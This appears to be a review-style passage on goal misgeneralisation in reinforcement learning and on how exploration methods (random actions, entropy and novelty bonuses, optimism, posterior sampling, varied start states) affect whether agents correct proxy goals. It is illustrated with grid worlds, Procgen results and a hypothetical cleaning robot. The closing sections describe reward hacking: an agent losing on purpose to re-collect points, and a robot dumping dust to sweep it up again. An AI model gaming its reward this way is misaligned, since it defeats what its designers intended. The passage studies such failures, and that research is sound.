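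Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, each for at least 3 billion steps in total, and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always still around in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the short episodes rarely encountered a situation where shields were useless. In the test, these agents destroyed the monsters and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They did not ignore apples altogether, so the researchers place their goal somewhere between the intended one and a preference for shields at all times. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

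The short episodes almost never included the situation that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. In the longer episodes, the proxy led the agent to that situation, because an agent that collects shields destroys the monsters, after which only apples give reward. The rules and the reward were the same in both cases, and billions of steps of practice did not make up for the missing situations. This is good evidence that the content of the data determined which goal the agent learned. But the designers again controlled that content, this time by choosing when the episode ended.

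### Trees that do not grow back

The tree-harvesting world goes further, because it has no episodes and no separate test phase. The agent acts and learns in a world that nobody resets, so any damage it does stays there. The world is a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. Chopping a tree earns 1 and removes it. With n trees standing, the chance that a new one appears is

$$r(n)=\max\Big(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\Big)$$

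A new tree appears on average about every 3.5 steps when nine trees are standing, every 11.5 steps when one is, and every million steps when none are.

At first the agent moved almost at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. With that many trees, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" led to much the same behavior, and every improvement in chopping raised the reward. The researchers measured how eagerly the agent chopped on a scale from 0, for a random policy, to 1, for one that goes greedily for trees. At its early peak of reward, the agent still scored well above 0 when only one to three trees were left. It cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world it was training in, and its reward fell to almost nothing for a long time.

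The agent then stopped chopping when one to three trees remained, and both the forest and the reward recovered. By the end, it left trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more, and most copies had between six and nine trees. Shah and colleagues show one randomly chosen run in detail and saw the same pattern in the others.

This is the clearest case of a proxy that leads to its own correction, and several features of the world made it possible. Pursuing the proxy led the agent directly to the loss, since better chopping meant fewer trees. The agent also had no other source of reward. The cleaning robot can respond to a ruined carpet by going back to the corridor for a reward of 0.6, but nothing in the bare forest rewarded the agent for carrying on as before. Resetting the world to ten trees every few steps would have hidden the damage, much as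 the short episodes hid the world without monsters.

The agent also needed some experience of the better behaviour. Suppose one tree has grown back in an otherwise empty copy. Two random cells in a 10-by-10 grid are 6.6 steps apart on average, so if the agent moves one cell at a time, there is about a 45% chance that a second tree will appear before the agent reaches the first. Even a greedy agent would therefore sometimes see that a forest with more trees grows faster.

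The correction came only after the agent had cleared most of the forests, too late to prevent the damage. It also depended on the minimum regrowth rate of one in a million, because with a minimum of zero the trees never came back.

An agent can also receive negative rewards without learning from them. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it does not know at the start. In training it often had a partner that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, although its observations included the negative rewards it was getting. The agent had not met such a partner in training, and by the time it did, its network's parameters no longer changed.

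### Goals that survive from earlier training

The 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests, based on CoinRun and the two grid worlds, that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that works in training. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) systematically studied the effect of earlier training. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it.

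Brown and Young first trained twelve agents on a single goal. They then trained copies of each on a second goal, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps. They tested every agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had encountered in training.

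The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that they had never had to choose during training. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of that agent's choices. Across a larger set of 298 agents, the scores predicted the remaining choices with 89.7% accuracy, not counting near-ties. This accuracy measures how consistent an agent's preferences are. Predicting those preferences from its training history alone is harder.

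Agents kept goals from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had brought it any reward for 3 million steps. A feature shared by both goals also interfered with learning to value new features. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

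Brown and Young explain both effects with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, which determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. If it is the only object in the maze, the agent goes for it with probability σ(v) = eᵛ/(1+eᵛ). The model then simulates training by gradient ascent on this probability plus an entropy bonus with weight τ:

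$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\;\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\;S^{\top}\phi$$

Here φ lists the features of the training object, and the matrix S describes how easily the network learns each feature and how much learning one affects the others. The middle factors are the same p(1−p) that slows learning in a softmax policy. Every update moves w in the direction set by the current object's features, and the updates stop when v reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.4 for the fitted τ of 0.698.

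A simplified example shows where the two effects come from. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, that nothing spills over, and that all values start at zero. Training on a blue diamond raises blue and diamond to 0.7 each. If the second goal is a red cross, its value starts at zero, so training raises red and cross to 0.7 each and leaves blue and diamond unchanged. Now suppose the first goal is a red diamond. The red cross then starts the second stage with a value of 0.7, because it is red. Training adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, half of what it would have been without the first stage. Diamond stays at 0.7, so right after training on the red cross, this agent would choose a red diamond over it 59% of the time. The fitted model gives different numbers, since real networks learn crosses far more easily than diamonds.

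From the training history alone, the model predicted which object the agent preferred with 87.7% accuracy, or 79.0% on a measure that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the second measure, a version given only the last stage scored 71.7%, and one that ignored the order of the stages scored 78.6%. Earlier training therefore matters, but its order matters less overall. Brown and Young did find strong order effects when the two goals shared a feature.

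Agents in these 108 runs met one object at a time. An agent that still valued blue diamonds lost no reward for it during the second stage, because there were no blue diamonds to pursue. The persistence of old goals therefore does not show that the agent avoided correction. Brown and Young also trained 190 agents in mazes that included a second object, which earned nothing, in at least one stage. In the model, training then lowers the value of that object in proportion to the probability that the agent goes for it. If the object resembled an old goal, the agent's lingering preference would make it go for the object more often, which would speed up the correction. A model fitted only to runs without such objects predicted the runs with them well, with a loss of 0.15 compared with 0.37 for uniform guesses. The evidence comes from one algorithm, one type of network and one random seed per agent,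 although the many combinations of goals partly make up for the single seed.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies only who collects the data while keeping the environment and the reward the same. Langosco and colleagues changed the levels, Shah and colleagues changed the length of the episodes, and Brown and Young changed the sequence of goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also changed the levels, using regret-based training to pick ones that expose a proxy. The tree-harvesting agent collected its own data, but it was not compared with a learner trained on data that another agent collected. The beekeeping task is the closest match, because some people saw the outcome of every trial and others saw only the outcomes of their own harvests. However, its learners were people and a model of human category learning.

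*Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) studies a related problem in offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed dataset. It varies how often the agent sees each example. Favouring examples on which the network was uncertain or made large errors reduced its reliance on misleading cues and raised its reward afterwards. So the mix of experience matters even when the environment stays the same, but the agent in this study does not act during training and so cannot avoid corrective experience through its own behaviour.

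Ostrovski and colleagues varied who collects the data by pairing an agent that plays with one that learns from its partner's data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended this design to agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it, and compared them on 31 tasks. In a simple maze, only the agent that collected its own data reached the goal. The states on its final route appeared a median of 650 times in the stored data, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the routes of two agents that learned from the same data without acting. Those two had drifted into places the data barely covered. Adding exploratory data improved such agents, as did letting them collect a small amount themselves, about 6% of the size of the dataset in one version. However, both studies measured score, not which goal the agents learned.

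A direct test could use a game version of the robot's building, in which the rooms are open but the proxy never leads the agent into them. One learner would train only on its own shifts. A second, with the same network and starting parameters, would get half of its data from a policy that often visits the rooms. The other half would be its own, because agents that learn only from another policy's data do badly for reasons unrelated to proxies. A third learner would get half of its data from another corridor sweeper, to check that outside data alone makes no difference. The researchers would then offer all three a choice between corridor and rooms, and test them on carpets, as Brown and Young did with their pairs of objects.

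If only the second learner dropped the proxy, the agent's own choice of data would explain why the proxy persisted. If all three kept it, the network's bias toward simple goals would be the better explanation, and more varied experience would help less than the coin experiment suggests.

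## What exploration methods can and cannot reach

In such a test, another policy would make the visits to the rooms, but an agent can also make them itself by exploring. Each exploration method adds its own rule to the learner, and that rule determines whether the robot ever gets through a closed door and whether it then stays long enough to learn about carpets.

Suppose the robot can move forward, move back, turn left or turn right. To enter the nearest room, it has to turn once and then move forward four times, going through a door that opens when pushed. At each of these five points, it habitually does something else, such as turning back towards the far end of the corridor.

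### Random actions

Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates highest. With ε at 10% and four actions, a given action other than the favourite has a probability of 0.1/4, or 0.025. The probability of five such actions in a row is

$$0.025^5\approx 9.8\times10^{-9}$$

or about 1 in 100 million. A robot that passes the door a hundred times per shift would go through it about once in a million shifts. Raising ε to 0.5 improves the odds to 1 in 33,000, but then half of everything the robot does is random, on the carpet as well as in the corridor. The 20% rate that helped in the Frozen T-Maze had a much shorter detour to cover.

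Under ε-greedy exploration, every sequence of actions stays possible, and classical convergence proofs rely on that. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) showed that this guarantees little in practice. The agent preferred a route straight down through an open grid. With ε at 0.5 or below, it hardly ever left a narrow band around that route, because the probability of moving consistently in any other direction shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) describes a similar exponential decline in the probability that language models reach states deep into a line of reasoning.

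Dabney and colleagues address this by repeating each random action for a random number of steps. If the probability of n repeats is proportional to 1/n², the robot makes the turn and the four forward steps in about 1 attempt in 15,000, several thousand times as often as before. This works because most of the detour is a straight line. A detour that needed five different actions would become even rarer than before.

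### Entropy bonuses

Policy gradient methods such as PPO usually have no separate exploration rule. They rely on the policy's own randomness, and an entropy bonus keeps that randomness from disappearing. The training objective becomes

$$J(\theta)+c\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big],\qquad H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy H is zero if the policy always takes the same action in state s, and highest if all actions are equally likely. With four actions, the maximum is log 4, or about 1.39. The weight c is often 0.01.

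For a single choice, the policy that maximises this objective gives each option a probability proportional to e^(r/c), where r is the option's average reward. A robot that is careful half the time earns an average of 0 in the rooms and 0.6 in the corridor. With c = 0.1, it would visit the rooms in about one shift out of 400. With c = 0.01, the odds are e⁻⁶⁰, so in practice it would never visit them. An entropy bonus therefore preserves variety among options that the agent rates almost equally, but the robot rates the rooms far below the corridor.

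The formula also scores each state separately. A robot that drifts left or right with equal probability at every step gets half of the maximum entropy without leaving the corridor. An agent can also raise its entropy by varying among actions that have the same effect. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on eight games from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with computer-generated levels that includes CoinRun. Procgen offers 15 actions, but only 4 to 11 have distinct effects in any one game, and between 32% and 66% of the agents' entropy was spread over actions with identical effects. If three of the 15 actions move the agent right, a policy that always goes right but picks evenly among them reaches 41% of the maximum entropy.

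One alternative is to reward variety in the states the agent visits. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, maximise the entropy of the state visitation distribution d:

$$H(d)=-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\log d(s)\big]$$

If the corridor has 20 squares and the rooms another 80, the highest entropy the robot can reach by staying in the corridor is log 20, or 3.0. Spreading its time evenly over the whole building gives log 100, or 4.6, so this objective gives the robot a reason to open doors. Nobody can compute d directly for a game with camera images, so Zisselman and colleagues reward the agent at each step according to how far the current image is from its near neighbours among earlier images in the same episode.

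### Counts and novelty

A novelty bonus adds a second reward i to the environment's own reward e, so that the agent trains on r = e + i. Where it is possible to count visits, a common choice is

$$i(s)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and β sets the weight. This changes the arithmetic of a long detour. Once the robot has made the turn by accident, the unfamiliar view earns it a bonus, so it learns to make the turn again, and from there it needs only one more lucky action to earn the next bonus. Ideally it would need about 40 attempts for each of the five actions, or 200 in all, instead of 100 million.

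The bonus also gives the robot time to practise in the rooms. Suppose visits are counted in whole shifts, and the robot ruins a carpet in half of its shifts in the rooms, so that those shifts earn 0 on average. Entering the rooms then beats the corridor as long as β/√n is above 0.6, ignoring the corridor's own bonus, which is tiny after so many shifts. With β = 1, that lasts for two shifts. With β = 6, it lasts for nearly a hundred, and the robot could ruin about fifty carpets in that time. If it becomes careful enough before the bonus fades, it will stay in the rooms for the ordinary reward. Otherwise it will go back to sweeping the corridor.

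Counting fails when no two camera images are the same. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replace the count with a prediction error. A target network f has random parameters that never change. A second network, the predictor, trains to reproduce the target's output on whatever the agent observes. The bonus for an observation x is the remaining error:

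$$i(x)=\lVert \hat f(x;\theta)-f(x)\rVert^2$$

The predictor does well on familiar observations and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the error works as a rough measure of novelty.

Burda and colleagues tested the bonus on Atari games in which rewards are so rare that ordinary agents often find none. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to collect keys and avoid deadly obstacles across 24 rooms to finish the first level. PPO alone averaged 2,497 points, PPO with the bonus 8,152, and the average human 4,753. An agent that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms. In Private Eye, the bonus raised PPO's score from 105 to 8,666. In Pitfall!, PPO found no positive reward with or without the bonus.

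The bonus did not help with plans that require giving up an immediate reward. The last room on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each door uses up a key, so the player has to leave two easier doors closed even though opening them would earn points right away. The agent rarely did this, and Burda and colleagues concluded that coordinated decisions over long periods were beyond their method.

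Novelty can also attract an agent to the wrong things. If the bonus is the error in predicting the next observation, an agent can collect it indefinitely by watching television static, which is unpredictable. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with such a bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could never predict which side of the boundary it would end up on. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its target network always gives the same output for a given observation.

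### When the features leave out the difference

A novelty signal needs a way to tell states apart. If it uses features the agent's own network has learned, it may miss the situations that would correct a proxy goal.

Suppose the robot's network has stopped using the floor sensor, as happens under policy confounding, and the robot counts visits using the network's representation. A carpet then has the same representation as the bare floor, which the robot has swept a million times. With β = 1, the bonus for entering the carpet is 0.001 instead of 1, so the argument is correct for this kind of signal.

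The argument would matter less in most buildings than it seems to. A room differs from a corridor in its walls, furniture and light as well as its floor, so a novelty bonus would draw the robot through the door even if it ignored the floor. It would then drive onto a carpet by accident and get the −1, which trains the network to use the sensor again. The argument matters most when a distinguishing situation differs from a familiar one only in the neglected feature, as in the Frozen T-Maze. To a network that goes by location alone, the top path after a purple signal is the same as the top path after a green one, so taking it earns no novelty bonus.

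Random network distillation does not depend on what the policy has learned. Its target network is random and receives the observation directly, so if the observation includes the signal, an unusual combination of signal and path can still produce a large prediction error. But the signal is visible only at the start of the maze, so the predictor would need the recent history as well as the current view to detect the combination.

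Fixed features have the opposite weakness. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) point out that bonuses based on estimated counts work well only if the underlying model generalises in a way that suits the task, and the model does not learn this from the task. Zisselman and colleagues, for instance, average each 3-by-3 block of pixels before comparing images, to save computation. A new background then affects the comparison much more than a coin or carpet edge that covers only a few pixels.

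Learned features can also drive good exploration if the agent does not learn them from reward. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that gets a description of one goal state but no reward. Its features come from learning which states tend to follow which, using data in a replay buffer, and the agent seeks states whose features resemble the goal's. The researchers proved for a simplified setting that training removes this resemblance from places the agent has searched without success, so the agent moves on to other places. The same pattern appeared when a table replaced the neural network.

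The paper also predicts that the agent will avoid a region whose features look unlike the goal, even if the goal is nearby, and its experiments support this. Errors in learned features therefore carry over to exploration that depends on them.

### Optimism and posterior sampling

Osband and colleagues distinguish three ways of exploring. Dithering, which includes ε-greedy, adds randomness to the agent's preferred actions. It wastes effort because the agent keeps trying actions it already knows are bad. Myopic exploration tries an action only if the action itself will provide information. Deep exploration also considers what the agent could learn later, so the agent may take several steps that reduce its reward and provide no information in order to reach a place where it will learn something. The robot needs deep exploration because it learns nothing about carpets by turning towards the door.

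One way to explore deeply is optimism, which means acting as if uncertain options were as good as they could plausibly be. A common rule of this kind, the upper confidence bound or UCB, picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

Q is the estimated return, t the number of decisions so far and N(s, a) the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. After a million decisions, the second term is about 1.2c for an action the agent has taken ten times and 0.005c for one it has taken half a million times. To reach distant places on purpose, the agent also has to carry this optimism back to the value estimates of the states that lead there. With a discount factor of 0.99, if an unfamiliar room has an optimistic value of 1.2, the turn in the corridor four steps earlier is worth about 1.15. This is more than the corridor's 0.6, so the robot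 deliberately makes the whole trip.

In posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a range of plausible values, draws one set from it, and acts as if that set were true for the whole episode. If the robot's estimate for the rooms is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the draw exceeds 0.6 in about one shift out of nine, and in those shifts the robot goes straight to a room. If the rooms still average 0 after a hundred visits, the standard deviation will be about 0.1, and the robot will visit them in less than one shift in a billion. If the robot has become more careful with practice, its estimate will be higher and it will visit the rooms more often.

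Osband and colleagues proved how well a method of this kind works when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. Its total loss compared with the best policy, on average over their prior distribution of problems, is at most

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{SAHL}\big)$$

for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and L episodes, where the notation hides constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√L, so four times as many episodes halve it. Dithering can instead need a learning time that grows exponentially with the number of states. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) gives a small example in which this happens both to ε-greedy and to Boltzmann exploration, which draws actions from a softmax over estimated values.

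These guarantees weaken with large networks. The ideal plan, which weighs every possible future observation, requires computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and even a correct range of plausible values cannot be computed for a neural network. A common substitute is to train several networks, or several output layers on a shared network, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The robot would then explore a room only if the networks or output layers disagreed about it.

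### Exploration and new levels

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue most directly that exploration during training prepares an agent for situations it does not need to master to score well. In their first experiment, the agent trains on a 5-by-5 grid, always starting in the same corner, with the goal four steps away along the edge. It earns 2 for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for each step that does not reach it. At test time it starts in a different corner. The agents learned a separate value for every square and action, so they could not generalise from one square to another.

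All the methods soon reached the best possible return in training, but their performance varied widely when the agent started from the new corner. Q-learning, which learns action values, had the worst and most variable results with ε-greedy exploration, and was still far behind at its best setting, ε = 0.9. With UCB exploration, it reliably found the best route from the new corner. Policy gradient with an entropy bonus performed between the two. A second grid, in which wind blew the agent off course only at test time, gave similar results.

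The ε-greedy agent's training return did not show how little it had learned about the rest of the grid. Exploration was not the only influence, since a method that updates the whole path after each episode also beat ε-greedy Q-learning, even though it too used ε-greedy exploration.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the connection with proxies using a simplified version of the Procgen game Bigfish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In their training level, swimming up is the quickest way to food. At the start of that level, the rules "swim up" and "avoid the big fish" lead to the same behaviour, but in a test level there is a big fish above the player. An agent that has also tried the longer way round, and has run into big fish from several directions, has the experience to tell the two rules apart. This is a thought experiment, and they did not test which rule their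 agents had learned.

For full games they built EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble). It starts from QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a whole distribution of returns for each action, as a list of N quantiles. EDE has M = 5 output layers that each make their own prediction θ. It measures uncertainty by how much they disagree about the same quantile:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}(s,a)-\bar\theta_j(s,a)\big)^2$$

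The bar marks the average over the five layers. σ leaves out the spread between quantiles, which reflects randomness in outcomes rather than gaps in the agent's knowledge. The agent takes the action with the highest Q plus a multiple of σ. It collects data with 64 parallel workers, and the most exploratory worker gives σ about 36 times as much weight as the least exploratory one. Jiang and colleagues varied the weight across workers because a network can forget parts of the environment after it has found a good policy, as the Frozen T-Maze agents did.

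Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps and tested them on the full range of levels, with five runs per game. EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, but results on individual games were more mixed. The table lists their test scores next to Keshari's scores for an agent that presses buttons at random on unseen levels.

| Game | Random play | PPO | EDE |
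|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 3.7 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 24.9 | 49.6 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 8.4 | 0.7 |

EDE scored below random play on Heist and Miner, though the two scores come from papers with different test set-ups. Part of the reason may be how EDE chooses actions. Keshari found that PPO agents scored below random play on both games when they always took their most probable action, but on Miner the same networks scored five times the random level when they sampled from their probabilities. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results on Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner to the need for long-range planning, which value-based methods handle badly.

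EDE may also do well on new levels mainly because it learned the game better. It scored 27.5 on Bigfish's training levels, compared with 9.2 for PPO. Jiang and colleagues accept that both explanations can be true. Only the grid experiment separates them, because every method had mastered the training task there. A comparison of exploration rules supports EDE's choice of signal. Exploring by total uncertainty, including uncertainty due to chance, made plain DQN worse, and repeating random actions improved QR-DQN only slightly.

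The objection about learned features applies to EDE, because its five output layers share one network that processes the image. If that network gives two situations the same features, each layer also gives both situations the same values. The disagreement between the layers is then the same for both, so the agent has no more reason to explore the rare situation than the familiar one.

Later work only partly confirms the idea. Zisselman and colleagues found that exploration carries over well to new levels. On Maze, with 200 training levels, an agent that learned only to visit varied states did 1.7% worse on new levels, compared with 38.8% for an agent that learned from reward. They then built a system that follows a group of reward-trained agents when they agree and explores when they do not. It solved 83% of new levels on Maze and 74% on Heist, two of the games on which EDE failed. But the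 benefit comes from exploring during the test, so these results do not show that exploration in training taught the reward-trained agents anything.

*Explore-Go* (2024) is closer to the original claim. It trains a separate agent on the random network distillation bonus and lets it act for up to 200 steps of pure exploration in Procgen. Scores may have improved on Bigfish, Plunder and StarPilot. According to the paper, the exploring agent was probably not very good, since methods that work in a single environment often do poorly when the levels keep changing. All of these studies measured scores, not which goal the agents had learned.

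### Plateaus in on-policy training

On-policy methods can stall for reasons other than too little exploration. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found plateaus that arise because the policy changes too much between rounds of data collection, given how noisy each batch is. The policy then moves around a good solution without settling on it. When they held each new policy of the stalled agents closer to earlier ones, learning resumed at once. Running more copies of the environment in parallel had a similar effect, and with over a million copies, performance in a varied physics simulation kept improving up to a trillion steps.

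Designers who see a flat reward curve could tell the two problems apart by the size of the updates. In Beukman and colleagues' plateaus, the updates stay large while the reward does not improve. The updates of the robot in the corridor are small, and its policy hardly changes. Running more copies of the robot would not help much, because copies with the same policy would mostly sweep corridors too, and the few shifts in a room would hardly affect the update.

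*Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (2026) attributes another stall, on a multi-stage robot-arm task, to PPO's critic, which gave credit to states rather than to the agent's actions. A signal that compares the values of actions within a group restored progress with almost no extra overhead. The paper leaves open what kind of signal would be enough for long tasks with rare rewards.

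*Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space* (Zhang, Deb and Mueller, 2025) explores among policies instead of actions. It reports that better policies often lie close to the path that PPO's updates take through the space of network parameters, so its add-on searches the surroundings of each update. This could help the robot reach the room, because a network with slightly different parameters makes the same unusual choice whenever it is in the same place, and could take all five steps in one attempt. But if the search keeps whichever policy scores best, it would reject one that enters the room and ruins the carpet, and would find only policies that open doors and already handle carpets well.

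Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, note that researchers understand exploration across states far less well than exploration across actions. Their method requires no separate exploration rule or tuning, and the data it needs grows only with the inverse square of the accepted error. This guarantee assumes that some optimal policy itself explores enough. The assumption fails in a building where the best policy never leaves the corridor. In such a building, an unseen loss can also persist without reducing reward.

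### Costs, dangers and unintended reward

A bonus changes what the agent trains to do. The agent that Zisselman and colleagues trained to visit varied states learned to avoid the goal of the maze, because reaching it ended the episode and left no chance to visit new states. This was harmless there because other agents pursued the goal. If a single agent trained on both rewards, a strong enough bonus for variety would compete with the task throughout training. Bonuses from counts or random network distillation shrink as the agent gains experience, so the original reward eventually dominates again. Their weight still matters. With a small weight, the robot stops practicing after two shifts, while a large weight keeps it among the carpets whether or not it improves.

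Novelty bonuses can also draw agents toward danger. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. They suggest that the bonus stays high because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. This tendency is useful for learning about unseen losses, because it takes the agent to places where penalties occur. In a real building, it would take the robot to the edge of a carpet again and again.

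Jiang and colleagues write that exploration should do no harm even where it does not help. That is reasonable for video games, where losing a life has no lasting consequences. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hu and Zhou, 2026) considers cases in which every sample needs a real customer or a laboratory animal. Its method fixes the number of interactions, T, in advance and chooses which actions to sample so that the probability of ending up with the wrong policy, roughly e^(−IT), falls at the highest possible rate I. The proofs cover small problems and ones with a linear structure. The method counts every interaction equally against T, so an interaction that ruined a carpet would use no more of the budget than an uneventful sweep.

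Designers can steer exploration away from danger. Bastankhah and colleagues report preliminary results on doing this with the features that guide their agent. But if the robot must never touch a carpet during training, it can't learn how to treat one from its own reward. The designers would also have to keep it off carpets after training, or teach it about them in some other way.

More exploration can also uncover unintended rewards. Burda and colleagues let the novelty bonus carry over from one game to the next so that the agent would not become too cautious about losing, but they did not carry over the game's own points. Otherwise, an agent could find a reward near the beginning, lose on purpose, and restart to collect it again indefinitely.

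The robot's reward has been correct so far. Suppose instead that the designers measured cleaning by the weight of dust in the robot's bin. This works well as long as the robot only sweeps, but a robot that tries unusual actions may find that it can empty the bin on the floor and sweep up the same dust again. Shang and colleagues found that wrong rewards on very improbable outputs hardly affect training, but the designers can no longer rely on this once a bonus makes such actions probable. Before adding a strong bonus, they would need to check the reward in every room and for every odd use of the brush. They could safely skip those checks while the robot only swept the corridor.

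## Supplying the missing situations from outside the agent

Designers can teach the robot about carpets without waiting for it to open a door. They can switch it on inside a room, train it in a building without a corridor, or let it learn from recordings of somebody else's shifts. They then control how much of its experience comes from rooms.

### Starting the agent somewhere else

Take the softmax version of the robot, which opens a door with probability p and then works carefully with probability q. Suppose the designers start a share s of its shifts inside a room, where it has to stay until the shift ends. With exact gradients, its carefulness then grows at about

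$$\frac{dq}{dt}\approx 4\,s\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

which is the earlier equation with s in place of p. If s is one tenth and the robot starts out careful half the time, q reaches 0.8 after about 16 time units. With a p of 0.001 and no help from the designers, this would take more than 1,600.

This deals with the unseen loss but does little for the missed gain. In this model, practice inside a room does not change what the robot does in the corridor. It still opens a door once in a thousand shifts, and needs at least another 1,266 units before it does so half the time. The designers also have to keep the door shut, because a robot that is free to leave may learn only to do that. As long as q is below 0.8, driving back to the corridor for 0.6 yields more reward than cleaning.

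*Explore-Go* describes a way to vary the starting points without choosing them by hand. At the beginning of each episode, a separate exploration policy acts for a random number of steps, up to a maximum K. The main agent then takes over from the state that policy reached and trains only on what happens next. This works even for PPO, which needs data from its current policy, because only that policy's starting point changes. An exploration policy that picks among the robot's four actions at random makes the five moves into the nearest room about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 100 million for a robot that explores with ε at 10%.

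The paper shows the effect in a small cross-shaped grid where background colour is falsely correlated with the right direction. The agent starts at the end of one of the four arms and has to reach the centre. Each starting arm has its own background colour, so an agent that always takes the direct route might move down whenever the background is blue and left whenever it is green. PPO learned all four versions perfectly but did not reliably find the centre on a white background. Adding up to eight random moves at the start sometimes put the agent on a different arm of the blue grid, where moving down is wrong. With this change, the agent learned more slowly but did much better on the white background.

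Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, distinguish two kinds of new situation. A state is reachable if some policy could encounter it during training, and unreachable otherwise. For example, the rooms in the robot's building are reachable because the doors open, while a white background is unreachable because no move changes the colour. An agent that acts well in every reachable state can handle any new starting point among them. Varied starts help with unreachable states only indirectly, by breaking correlations that hold along the usual route. The effect resembles data augmentation in image recognition, where programmers crop or recolour training pictures so that a network learns to ignore those differences.

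### When extra states add false correlations

Explore-Go throws away everything that happens during the exploration phase, which looks wasteful. The reason lies in how methods such as DQN learn values. They train the estimate Q(s, a) towards a target

$$y=r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state. The second term is the network's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot's data contain a random step through a door but no sweep inside the room, and the network rates "straight ahead, brush down" at 0.6 everywhere. The target for going through the door is then about 0.6, although what the robot would do next earns −1. To reproduce a wrong target, the network probably has to tie it to some accidental feature, such as the colour of that door. Random data can therefore remove one false correlation and introduce another.

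Weltevrede and colleagues used a grid world of four connected rooms to look for a trade-off between the variety of an agent's experience and the accuracy of its value estimates. They trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 unreachable ones with different doorways and goals. Adding a few random moves to DQN's replay buffer hardly affected its training score and slightly improved its test score, but its value estimates became less accurate. DQN with Explore-Go had more accurate value estimates and an even higher test score. Giving parallel workers different exploration weights, as Jiang and colleagues do, covered more of the environment than Explore-Go but led to worse test scores. Explore-Go's test scores fell when the researchers added data from its exploration phase to the buffer. They point out that these comparisons do not fully isolate the trade-off.

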